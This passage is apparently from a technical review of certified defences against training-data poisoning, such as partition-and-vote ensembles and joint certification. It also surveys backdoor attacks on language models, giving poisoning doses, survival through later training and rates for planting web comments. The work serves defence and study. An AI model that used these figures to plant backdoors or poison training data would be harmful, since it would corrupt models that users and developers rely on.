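Ghitu and Wicker tested OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, which have roughly one, two and four billion parameters. They split a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 shards. They trained a copy of the model on each shard with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The attacker can alter only the preference data, not the original model's training data. The base models sample tokens with some randomness, so the proof requires fixed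 random seeds during both training and generation.

The table gives the share of prompts whose first token provably stays the same. The run-off figures are per sample.

| Model | Budget K | Plain vote, per sample | Plain vote, jointly | Run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.64% | 95.14% | 100.0% |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.21% | 71.57% | 96.33% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.54% | 46.28% | 62.01% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.30% | 88.42% | 100.0% |
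| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.23% | 54.42% | 90.62% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.60% | 9.43% | 42.41% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.81% | 93.00% | 100.0% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.41% | 70.00% | 94.79% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.54% | 22.12% | 53.86% |

For Gemma and Qwen at K = 9, the joint figure is below the per-sample one. This cannot happen if both figures use the same prompts and votes and the program is correct and fully solved. The likely reason is that the two columns come from different prompts. Gemma's per-sample figures are all consistent with a test set of 1,344 prompts (9.598% is 129 of them), and its joint figures with one of 700 (9.428% is 66 of them). Samples of these sizes can easily differ by two percentage points, so most of the gains for OLMo and Qwen could be chance, but Gemma's nine-point gain at K = 5 is too large to be explained that way.

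The run-off appears to help far more than joint certification, but its figures also need checking. When two tokens hold nearly all the votes, the second round repeats the first, so a run-off cannot help if the vote between them is close. A result of 100% at K = 1 for all three models would mean that the test prompts produced almost no close two-way votes.

Ghitu and Wicker also report the average number of tokens that stay stable from the start of a reply. At K = 1, joint certification raises this figure from 6.14 to 7.28 for OLMo. They call the joint figure a proxy, and it is not a guarantee. If 90% of prompts keep their first token and 90% keep their second, only 80% are sure to keep both, because different prompts may fail at each position.

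### The large gains in validity

Joint certification reportedly has a much larger effect on validity. The harmful targets were the "helpful but unsafe" answers in the preference data. For OLMo at K = 9, the share of prompts on which no attack can force the first harmful token rises from 54.78% to 99.00%. The average length of harmful text that the certificate rules out rises from 9.21 to 22.85 tokens.

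Per-sample results at a smaller budget show that the first of these gains is too large. At K = 7, OLMo's per-sample figure is 82.57%, so seven poisoned examples can bring the target at least level on the other 17.43% of prompts. Suppose an attacker with nine examples picks nine of the 20 shards at random to poison. Of the votes that seven examples can bring level, the hardest to overturn is 17 to 3 against a target that loses ties. The attack then succeeds if at most one of the nine shards was already voting for the target, which has a probability of 11/19, or about 58%.

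A random choice of nine shards therefore breaks, on average, at least 58% of 17.43%, or about 10%, of all prompts. The most damaging choice breaks at least that many, so at most about 90% of prompts can survive. The same calculation gives limits for the other two models.

| Model | Per sample, K = 7 | Per sample, K = 9 | Jointly, K = 9, as reported | Highest joint figure possible at K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
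| OLMo-1B | 82.57% | 54.78% | 99.00% | 89.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | 65.63% | 26.19% | 95.50% | 80.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 72.57% | 38.61% | 92.59% | 84.1% |

All three reported figures exceed their limits by 8 to 15 percentage points. Different test prompts could shift the limits by a few points but are unlikely to explain the whole excess. The limits are also generous because they ignore prompts that take eight or nine poisoned examples to break, and a real attacker would not choose at random.

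### Errors in the printed program

The program as printed contains an error that would produce inflated figures of this kind. Each shard has a threshold for how much poison the attacker needs to change its vote. Ghitu and Wicker set it to 1 for shards that already vote for the harmful token and to K + 1, which is more than the attacker has, for all others. The attacker can therefore change only votes that are already for the harmful token. If no base model votes for that token, the program's result is that no attack can succeed. The proof in the appendix correctly treats shards that already vote for the harmful token as the ones the attacker cannot exploit.

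The theorem about the program also wrongly describes the program's maximum as the share of prompts that keep their safe predictions, when it is the share that the attacker breaks. The reported figures fall as the budget grows, which suggests that the published results correctly use the share kept.

The program is still unsound if the thresholds are reversed. It gives each poisoned shard two points if its model voted for one of the leading tokens and one point if it voted for any other non-target token, and it counts an attack as successful only if the points reach a threshold. Suppose "Sorry" and "I" have six votes each, "Sure" has none, and eight other tokens have one vote each. An attacker who poisons seven of the eight shards that voted for those other tokens makes "Sure" win with seven votes. These shards earn only seven points, below the threshold of 7⅓, so the program misses the attack.

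A sound program can compare the target with each competing token separately. Let a<sub>j</sub> be 1 if the attacker poisons shard j, and let e<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the target t<sub>i</sub> wins on prompt i. The program maximises the sum of the e<sub>i</sub>, with at most K poisoned shards, subject to

$$\big(V_i(c) - V_i(t_i) + \mathbf{1}[c \text{ wins a tie}]\big)\, e_i \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} u_{ijc}\, a_j \quad \text{for every token } c \neq t_i.$$

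The weight u<sub>ijc</sub> is 2 if model j voted for c, 1 if it voted for neither c nor the target, and 0 if it voted for the target. The target has to overtake every other token, whereas in the joint program for stability only one rival has to overtake the predicted class. At most 20 tokens receive votes from 20 models, so each prompt needs few constraints.

The printed program for stability has the same reversed thresholds, but the stability results must have come from different code, because the printed program would certify at least 70% of OLMo's prompts at K = 9 and the reported figure is 46.28%. Even with the thresholds corrected, the program tracks only the runner-up token and can miss attacks that make a third token win, so the joint stability figures may also be somewhat too high.

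These errors don't affect the per-sample results. But until somebody solves a sound program on the same votes, the 99.00% figure is not evidence that joint certification greatly improves validity.

### Tool calls and the cost of voting

The largest experiment used per-sample certificates. Ghitu and Wicker trained a one-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools, using 500 shards of 100 examples each. The median radius was 249, close to the maximum of 250. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful, so the smallest successful attack usually promotes the runner-up. This makes the result close to an ordinary stability certificate. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training.

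Certificates of this size require many shards. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their attack on language models, and they found that the number needed during fine-tuning also stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Certifying any prediction against 250 insertions takes at least 501 shards, while 20 shards can certify a prediction against at most nine or ten insertions.

Generation took 150 seconds when the 500 base models ran one after another on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel could cut this to 0.3 seconds but would require hardware for 500 models at once. For longer text, all the models must finish voting on one token before any can start on the next. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

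Voting on whole phrases also saves time. Certifying validity with five-token phrases takes about a fifth of the computation needed with single tokens, and Ghitu and Wicker report similar guarantees. Longer phrases spread the votes over many slightly different wordings, which weakens the certificates. Later phrases in a reply were often more stable than early ones because the models had settled into standard refusals, so this stability is weak evidence that the answers are useful.

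The ensembles also did well against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. For OLMo, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.73% with the ensemble. This much poison almost certainly reaches all 20 shards, so no certificate applies. Part of the drop may also come from shorter training rather than voting. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each base model for only 250, and the comparison doesn't include a base model on its own.

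### Other defences for language models

Distillation could replace the many models with one, which would take less compute to run. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train one model on each data source, have these models generate new training answers by consensus, and train a single new model on those answers. In one test, two sources both taught their models to end with a joke, but each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The final model kept the joke in 94.1% of 320 responses and never used either opening word.

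The method has no certificate. A proof about the ensemble would apply to the final model only if every token of the new training answers were provably stable, because one changed answer could affect what the final model learns. Narang and colleagues also object to budgets that count examples, because a malicious supplier can corrupt everything it contributes. If each supplier had its own shard, DPA could count corrupted suppliers instead, but a useful certificate would then require many suppliers.

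Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee about whole outputs without needing a list of harmful ones. Their algorithm assumes that at least s of M models are safe, without knowing which. It draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities that the models give it}}{\text{average of all } M \text{ probabilities}}.$$

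If an output has probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001 under three models, and s is 2, the algorithm accepts it about 3% of the time. After R rejected candidates, it gives no answer. The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability of one under the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

This guarantee could also apply to shards. An attacker with K poisoned examples can affect at most K base models, so at least M − K are untouched and s can be M − K. The bound would hold for each prompt separately and be useful only if the untouched models rarely produce harmful text. However, the algorithm may often refuse to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may agree too little on the probabilities of long texts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises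 the frequent refusals and finds that protection weakens sharply when an attacker controls the unsafe models.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) trains a single model, without voting, after removing the K most influential preference pairs. *SMSR* (2026) certifies AI agents against poisoned entries in their stored memory, and *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds the effect of poisoned passages that a model retrieves while answering. These last two concern text that reaches the model after training, so their guarantees do not cover poisoned training data.

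## What must a certificate cover before someone can rely on it?

A certified accuracy applies to N inputs whose correct labels the defender already knows, but users will submit other inputs. For a single new input, a voting ensemble gives a per-sample certificate along with the prediction, because both come from the base models' votes. A batch certificate covers only the inputs used to compute it, so extending it to future inputs takes a statistical argument.

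### From a test set to a population

The following calculation bounds the worst-case error of a DPA ensemble over a population, assuming the test points are a random sample from it. The M base models are fixed. For a set S of K shards, let e<sub>S</sub>(x, y) be 1 if an attacker who controls the votes of those shards can make the ensemble mislabel x, and 0 otherwise. Let p(S) be the average of e<sub>S</sub> over the population and p̂(S) its average over the N test points. The joint program finds the largest p̂(S), but a user wants to know the largest p(S).

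For one fixed S, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can fall below the true average:

$$\Pr\big[\,p(S) > \hat p(S) + t\,\big] \;\le\; e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

The attacker chooses S, so the bound has to hold for every S at once. Controlling fewer than K shards never helps the attacker, which leaves "M choose K" sets to consider. By the union bound, the probability that the inequality fails for at least one set is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Setting that sum equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

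$$\max_S p(S) \;\le\; \max_S \hat p(S) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{M}{K} + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 50 shards, K = 10, 10,000 test points and 95% confidence, the correction for joint certification is 3.6 percentage points. The correction for per-sample counting is only 1.2 points, because that method checks one fixed condition for each input (whether any attack within the budget can break it), so the term for the number of sets disappears. At these settings, joint certification therefore gives the better guarantee for the population only if it beats per-sample counting by more than 2.4 points on the test set.

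The table shows the CIFAR-10 results of Chen and colleagues for 50 shards after both corrections. It uses their joint figures for the test set split into groups, which are valid lower bounds, so the argument still holds.

| Budget K | Joint gain on the test set | Gain needed | Population accuracy, per sample | Population accuracy, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points | 57.4% | 58.5% |
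| 10 | 4.1 points | 2.4 points | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 15 | 3.9 points | 2.7 points | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 2.9 points | 18.4% | 18.2% |

Joint certification keeps less than half of its advantage at K = 5, 10 and 15, and loses all of it at K = 20. On the two-class Bank and Electricity data, the joint gain is too small at every budget that Chen and colleagues tested. More test points would help, since quadrupling N halves both corrections. A defender can also calculate both bounds and keep the better one. This means splitting the 5% risk of error between them, which raises the corrections only to 3.7 and 1.4 points.

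The 3.6 points are probably too many. Two attacks that share nine of their ten shards break mostly the same inputs, but the union bound treats them as unrelated.

The comparison changes if the training data may already contain poison from an attacker who had seen the test set. That attacker could cause errors only outside the test set, leaving the measured accuracy normal. The joint bound still holds for this ensemble, because whether control of S can break an input depends only on the votes of the other shards, which the attacker has not touched, and the union bound covers every choice of S. The smaller per-sample correction no longer applies, because the set of breakable inputs depends on models that the attacker shaped to fit the test points. Both methods need the 3.6-point correction, and the joint figure is at least as good as the per-sample figure at every budget.

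None of this helps if future inputs come from a different population, such as photographs from a new type of camera, though a per-sample certificate for a new input would still be valid.

### Older guarantees on overall loss

Researchers bounded a model's overall performance under attack before they certified single predictions. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who sees n clean training examples and adds ηn poisoned ones. The defender discards every example outside a "feasible set" F, for instance everything too far from the average of its class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. For any parameters θ, the training loss per clean example is at most

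$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_k, y_k) \;+\; \eta \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The second term is the damage if the attacker puts all the poison at the single worst point that passes the filter. Training minimises the loss, so the smallest value of U(θ) limits what any attack can do to it. The search for that minimum also produces an actual attack, whose damage shows how loose the bound is.

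This guarantee is already joint, because one classifier incurs the whole loss. It assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples.

Steinhardt and colleagues certify against far larger poisoning budgets than any voting ensemble does. With 30% added poison, they certify an error of at most 7% for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and 10% for telling dogs from fish. DPA's median certificate on MNIST, by comparison, is 448, or 0.75% of the training set. But the 30% results assume a filter that uses the true class averages. When the filter estimates them from the poisoned data, an attacker can move the averages and then get more harmful examples past it, which raised the error on the digits to 40%. The dataset also matters, since adding 3% poison to film reviews raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the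 filter used the true averages.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee of another kind. It requires a training algorithm A to add enough randomness that no single example has much influence on the result. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one item, and any set T of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in T] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in T].$$

A smaller ε means less influence. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the inequality K times, once for each changed item, so an attacker can multiply the expected error on a batch by at most e<sup>Kε</sup>. With ε = 0.1 and an expected error of 5% without poison, the limit is 13.6% at K = 10 and 37% at K = 20. At K = 30 the limit exceeds 100%, so it allows any error rate.

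The expectation is over the algorithm's random noise. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the algorithm generates the noise but not which values it drew, whereas DPA's proof holds even if the attacker knows every random seed. The attacks that Ma and colleagues tested did less damage than their bound allows, so the real protection may be stronger.

Certifying the batch jointly does not improve this bound. The expected error on each test point grows by a factor of at most e<sup>Kε</sup>, so bounding the points separately and averaging gives the same result as bounding the whole batch. If the defender also caps each point's error at 100%, the separate bounds can give a tighter result.

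### Which predictions survive?

A batch certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions will withstand poisoning, but not which ones. Suppose three clinics, A, B and C, each send ten scans to an ensemble with five shards and two classes, and every scan gets the correct label by 3 votes to 2. The correct votes come from shards 1, 2 and 3 on all of A's scans, from shards 3, 4 and 5 on all of B's, and from shards 1, 2 and 4 on all of C's.

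With one poisoned example, an attacker can cause every scan from two clinics to be misclassified. Poisoning shard 1, for instance, does this to clinics A and C. No shard's model votes correctly at all three clinics, so at least ten of the 30 predictions stay correct. But no single clinic is guaranteed any correct predictions, because the attacker can choose to cause errors on all ten of its scans.

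Suppose instead that each clinic's ten scans cover all ten possible majorities of three shards. Poisoning any one shard breaks six scans at every clinic and leaves four intact.

| Source of the correct votes | Certified per sample | Certified for all 30 scans | Certified for each clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three shards for every scan at a clinic | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| A different three shards for each scan at a clinic | 0% | 40% | 40% |

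The clinics' positions are very different, even though the per-sample figures are identical and the batch figures are close. Only a separate certificate for each clinic shows this difference. The defender computes each certificate by running the joint program on that clinic's scans alone, with the full budget.

Chen and colleagues' joint result for CIFAR-10 at K = 10 allows up to 4,887 errors, so it also guarantees nothing for any single class of 1,000 test images.

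Certificates for separate groups describe different attacks, so a reader shouldn't add up their losses as if the attacks could all happen together. In the first row of the table, any one of the three clinics could lose all its correct predictions, but at least one will keep them.

Small groups also require larger statistical corrections. For a population guarantee that holds for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, with 1,000 test images per class and K = 10, the joint correction is 11.9 percentage points and the per-sample correction is 5.1. Joint certification would have to gain nearly seven points over per-sample certification within a class to be worthwhile.

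A patient who wants to know whether their own diagnosis is safe needs a per-sample certificate, so a report on a model should give both per-sample and batch figures.

### How large should the budget be?

Research papers tend to report whatever poisoning budgets a method can certify, but a defender needs to know how many poisoned examples an attacker could get into the data and how many an attack requires.

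Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor, and certifying against that many takes at least 501 shards. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Splitting those tokens among 501 shards leaves about 520 million for each, which at the same ratio is enough for a base model of only 26 million parameters.

Certificates for K = 10 therefore rule out attacks far smaller than those that worked on language models in these experiments. They may still matter for other attacks, since 250 documents is not a proven minimum for every attack goal.

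Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors can survive it and cause a model to take harmful actions as an agent. Success increased with model size. At the smallest dose, 2,500 documents among 100 billion tokens, the backdoor still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Certifying against 2,500 inserted documents would require splitting the data into at least 5,001 shards of about 20 million tokens, each enough to train a model of about one million parameters.

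Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, which makes the problem worse. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Splitting the largest mixture, which had 6,362 examples, into the 1,501 shards needed for K = 750 would leave about four examples per shard.

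If an attack needs the same number of documents regardless of dataset size, partitioning works better on larger datasets. The number of shards can stay at 501 while each shard grows, which improves the base models. The obstacle is then the compute needed to train and run 501 models. But Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset also gives attackers more places to insert documents, so the number of poisoned documents a certificate must cover may have to grow too.

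In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They simulated comments on web pages and followed them through text extraction and filtering. About 3.4% of pages accepted comments, 72% of the comments on those pages survived extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these shares gives 0.13% of all pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated posting. Filtering forces the attacker to try more pages for each document that survives, but it doesn't set an upper limit on K.

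For some goals, a certificate should cover a share of the dataset rather than a fixed number of poisoned samples. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much random corruption worsens a language model's predictions on clean text, and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. A defender worried about general quality should therefore let K grow in proportion to the dataset. DPA can do this by keeping shards the same size and adding more of them as the dataset grows, which raises the largest possible certificate in the same proportion.

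### Data that arrive over time

An attacker who can post one fake review can usually post a thousand, so any fixed limit K on the number of poisoned examples may be too small. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attack's timing instead. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it started, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned example. Within the timing limits, the attacker may insert or delete any number of examples.

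One defence trains one base model per month and lets the most recent M models vote. If an attack started at most τ months before the end of collection, only the latest τ models can have been trained on poisoned data. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline, and the attacker was active for the last six months. If the 18 older models cast 14 votes for politics and 4 for world news, the attacker cannot change the label, because world news would get only 10 votes even if all six newer models voted for it.

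With this budget, per-sample and joint certification give the same result. The attacker does best by controlling all of the latest τ models, whichever headline is the target, so one attack can break every prediction that can be broken.

A limit on an attack's duration leaves a small gap between per-sample and joint certificates, because the attacker has to choose when to start. An attack that lasts τ months reaches τ consecutive models, or τ + w − 1 if each model trains on the last w months. With 24 models there are at most 24 windows to try, so the exact worst case for a batch can be found in moments, without an NP-hard search. The population correction for 10,000 test points also falls, from 3.6 percentage points to 1.8. Wang and Feizi report only per-sample results, so how much joint certification gains is unknown.

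The test used 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the predictions withstood attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Training on only the latest month was 54% accurate, and voting reduced accuracy only slightly.

The proof requires that attackers cannot backdate their examples. It still holds if they delay a genuine example by blocking it and posting it again later, because the new date falls within the attack. A publisher's own records may meet this requirement, but dates that contributors enter themselves do not.

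Some models learn continuously from user feedback, so an attacker can watch the model and adapt. DPA's proof covers adaptive attackers if the defender trains from scratch on the collected data, the total number of changes is at most K, and the attack does not alter what honest users contribute. The proof does not cover a model that updates after each example.

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adapts as the model learns. At each step, the model receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability, and the attacker chooses that example after seeing everything the model has learned so far. Bose and colleagues bound the average loss that the attacker can cause in the long run. Since all the losses come from one evolving model, the bound is joint across inputs. They have worked out the bound for estimating an average and for linear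 classifiers, with 1% to 5% poison. In one experiment, the model learned to score the helpfulness of chatbot answers from features that a pretrained language model supplied. A low long-run average can include short periods of high loss, so a user who needs protection at every moment would need a different guarantee.

### Triggers in the test input

The input a certificate must cover depends on the type of attack. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) requires a guarantee for the clean input in ordinary poisoning, but for the input with the trigger in a backdoor attack.

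A certified accuracy computed on clean test images therefore guarantees nothing about images with a trigger. Ordinary testing can also miss the problem. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues performed as well as clean ones on inputs without the trigger.

Per-sample certificates are more useful here. When somebody submits an image with a trigger, the base models vote on that exact image. If the image's certificate is at least K and the attacker stayed within K, training on clean data would have given the same label, so the poison did not cause that label. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The label may still be wrong if the trigger would also fool a cleanly trained ensemble.

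A batch guarantee is harder, because the defender has to consider every trigger the attacker might use. The defender could combine DPA with certificates against small changes to the input. A base model's vote would count as safe only if no small change could alter it, and the defender would treat all other votes as under the attacker's control. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that certificates against small changes don't cover triggers that are physical objects or ordinary features of a scene.

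Another approach is to add random noise to the training data and the test input. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that this can work in theory but reports limited effectiveness. *CBD* (2023) instead certifies detection, guaranteeing that its method will identify a backdoored model if the trigger meets certain conditions. A defender could then reject the model, but would not learn how many predictions the backdoor affects.

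### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". They write mainly about certificates against altered test inputs, which give a distance within which an input can change without changing the model's label. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, so a certificate does not show that an input is clean or its label correct. They add that certificates can guide attackers towards weak inputs, and that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

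The first objection applies to poisoning only if the attacker makes more than K changes, because a certificate of size K also covers undoing up to K changes. An attacker who exceeds that budget can make a wrong label look safe. For example, an attacker who controls 40 of 50 shards can replace a correct label with a wrong one that wins by 40 votes to 10 and has a certificate of 14 or 15, depending on the tie-break. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker is limited to the certified range, so the dispute is about whether K is realistic. A certificate for a new, unlabelled input also doesn't show that the predicted label is correct, although certified accuracy does take correctness into account.

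Joint certification could help guide attackers, because the solver's search for the worst case finds a list of shards whose poisoning would do great damage. The defender can publish the certified accuracy and keep that list private, but this gives only modest protection, since an attacker who knows the data and the training procedure can run the same search.

Attackers can also target the certificates. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes models in which a trigger lowered certified robustness to input changes by up to 85 percentage points, while results on ordinary inputs looked normal. If a system sends every uncertified input to a human reviewer, such an attack could overwhelm the reviewers. In those experiments, the attacker controlled the entire training procedure. In DPA, one poisoned example can lower a certificate by at most one.

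Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their argument. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but believe overconfidence could cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that other people in an organisation will also read the results, and that even specialists need to know what a guarantee leaves out.

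The reply about partial improvement seems right for a defender who would otherwise have only heuristic defences, provided the certificate does not replace them. The reply is weaker when certification makes the model much less accurate. Even without poisoning, DPA with 50 shards labels only about 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, well below what a single modern network achieves, and users get this lower accuracy whether or not anyone attacks.

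### What a useful certificate should state

A certificate must come with the following information for a reader to judge it. The examples use Chen and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 with 50 shards.

- **The budget and how it counts changes.** Here K = 10 applies to the whole period of data collection, and an altered image counts twice. The defender should explain why an attacker could not exceed it.
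- **Accuracy without poison, per sample and for the batch.** These are 69.96%, 47.05% and 51.13%. The batch figure is a lower bound from an unfinished search, with the test set split into groups.
- **The population and the confidence level.** If the test images are a random sample, at least 47.5% of future images keep their correct labels under the worst attack, with 95% confidence.
- **The lowest figure for any group that matters.** Chen and colleagues report none, so a user who cares about one class would have to calculate it.
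- **What the attacker cannot touch.** The proof assumes repeatable training and test inputs without triggers. If the base models used pretrained features, it would also have to assume that those features were clean.
- **When the certificate expires.** Retraining on new data changes the votes, so the defender has to calculate every figure again.
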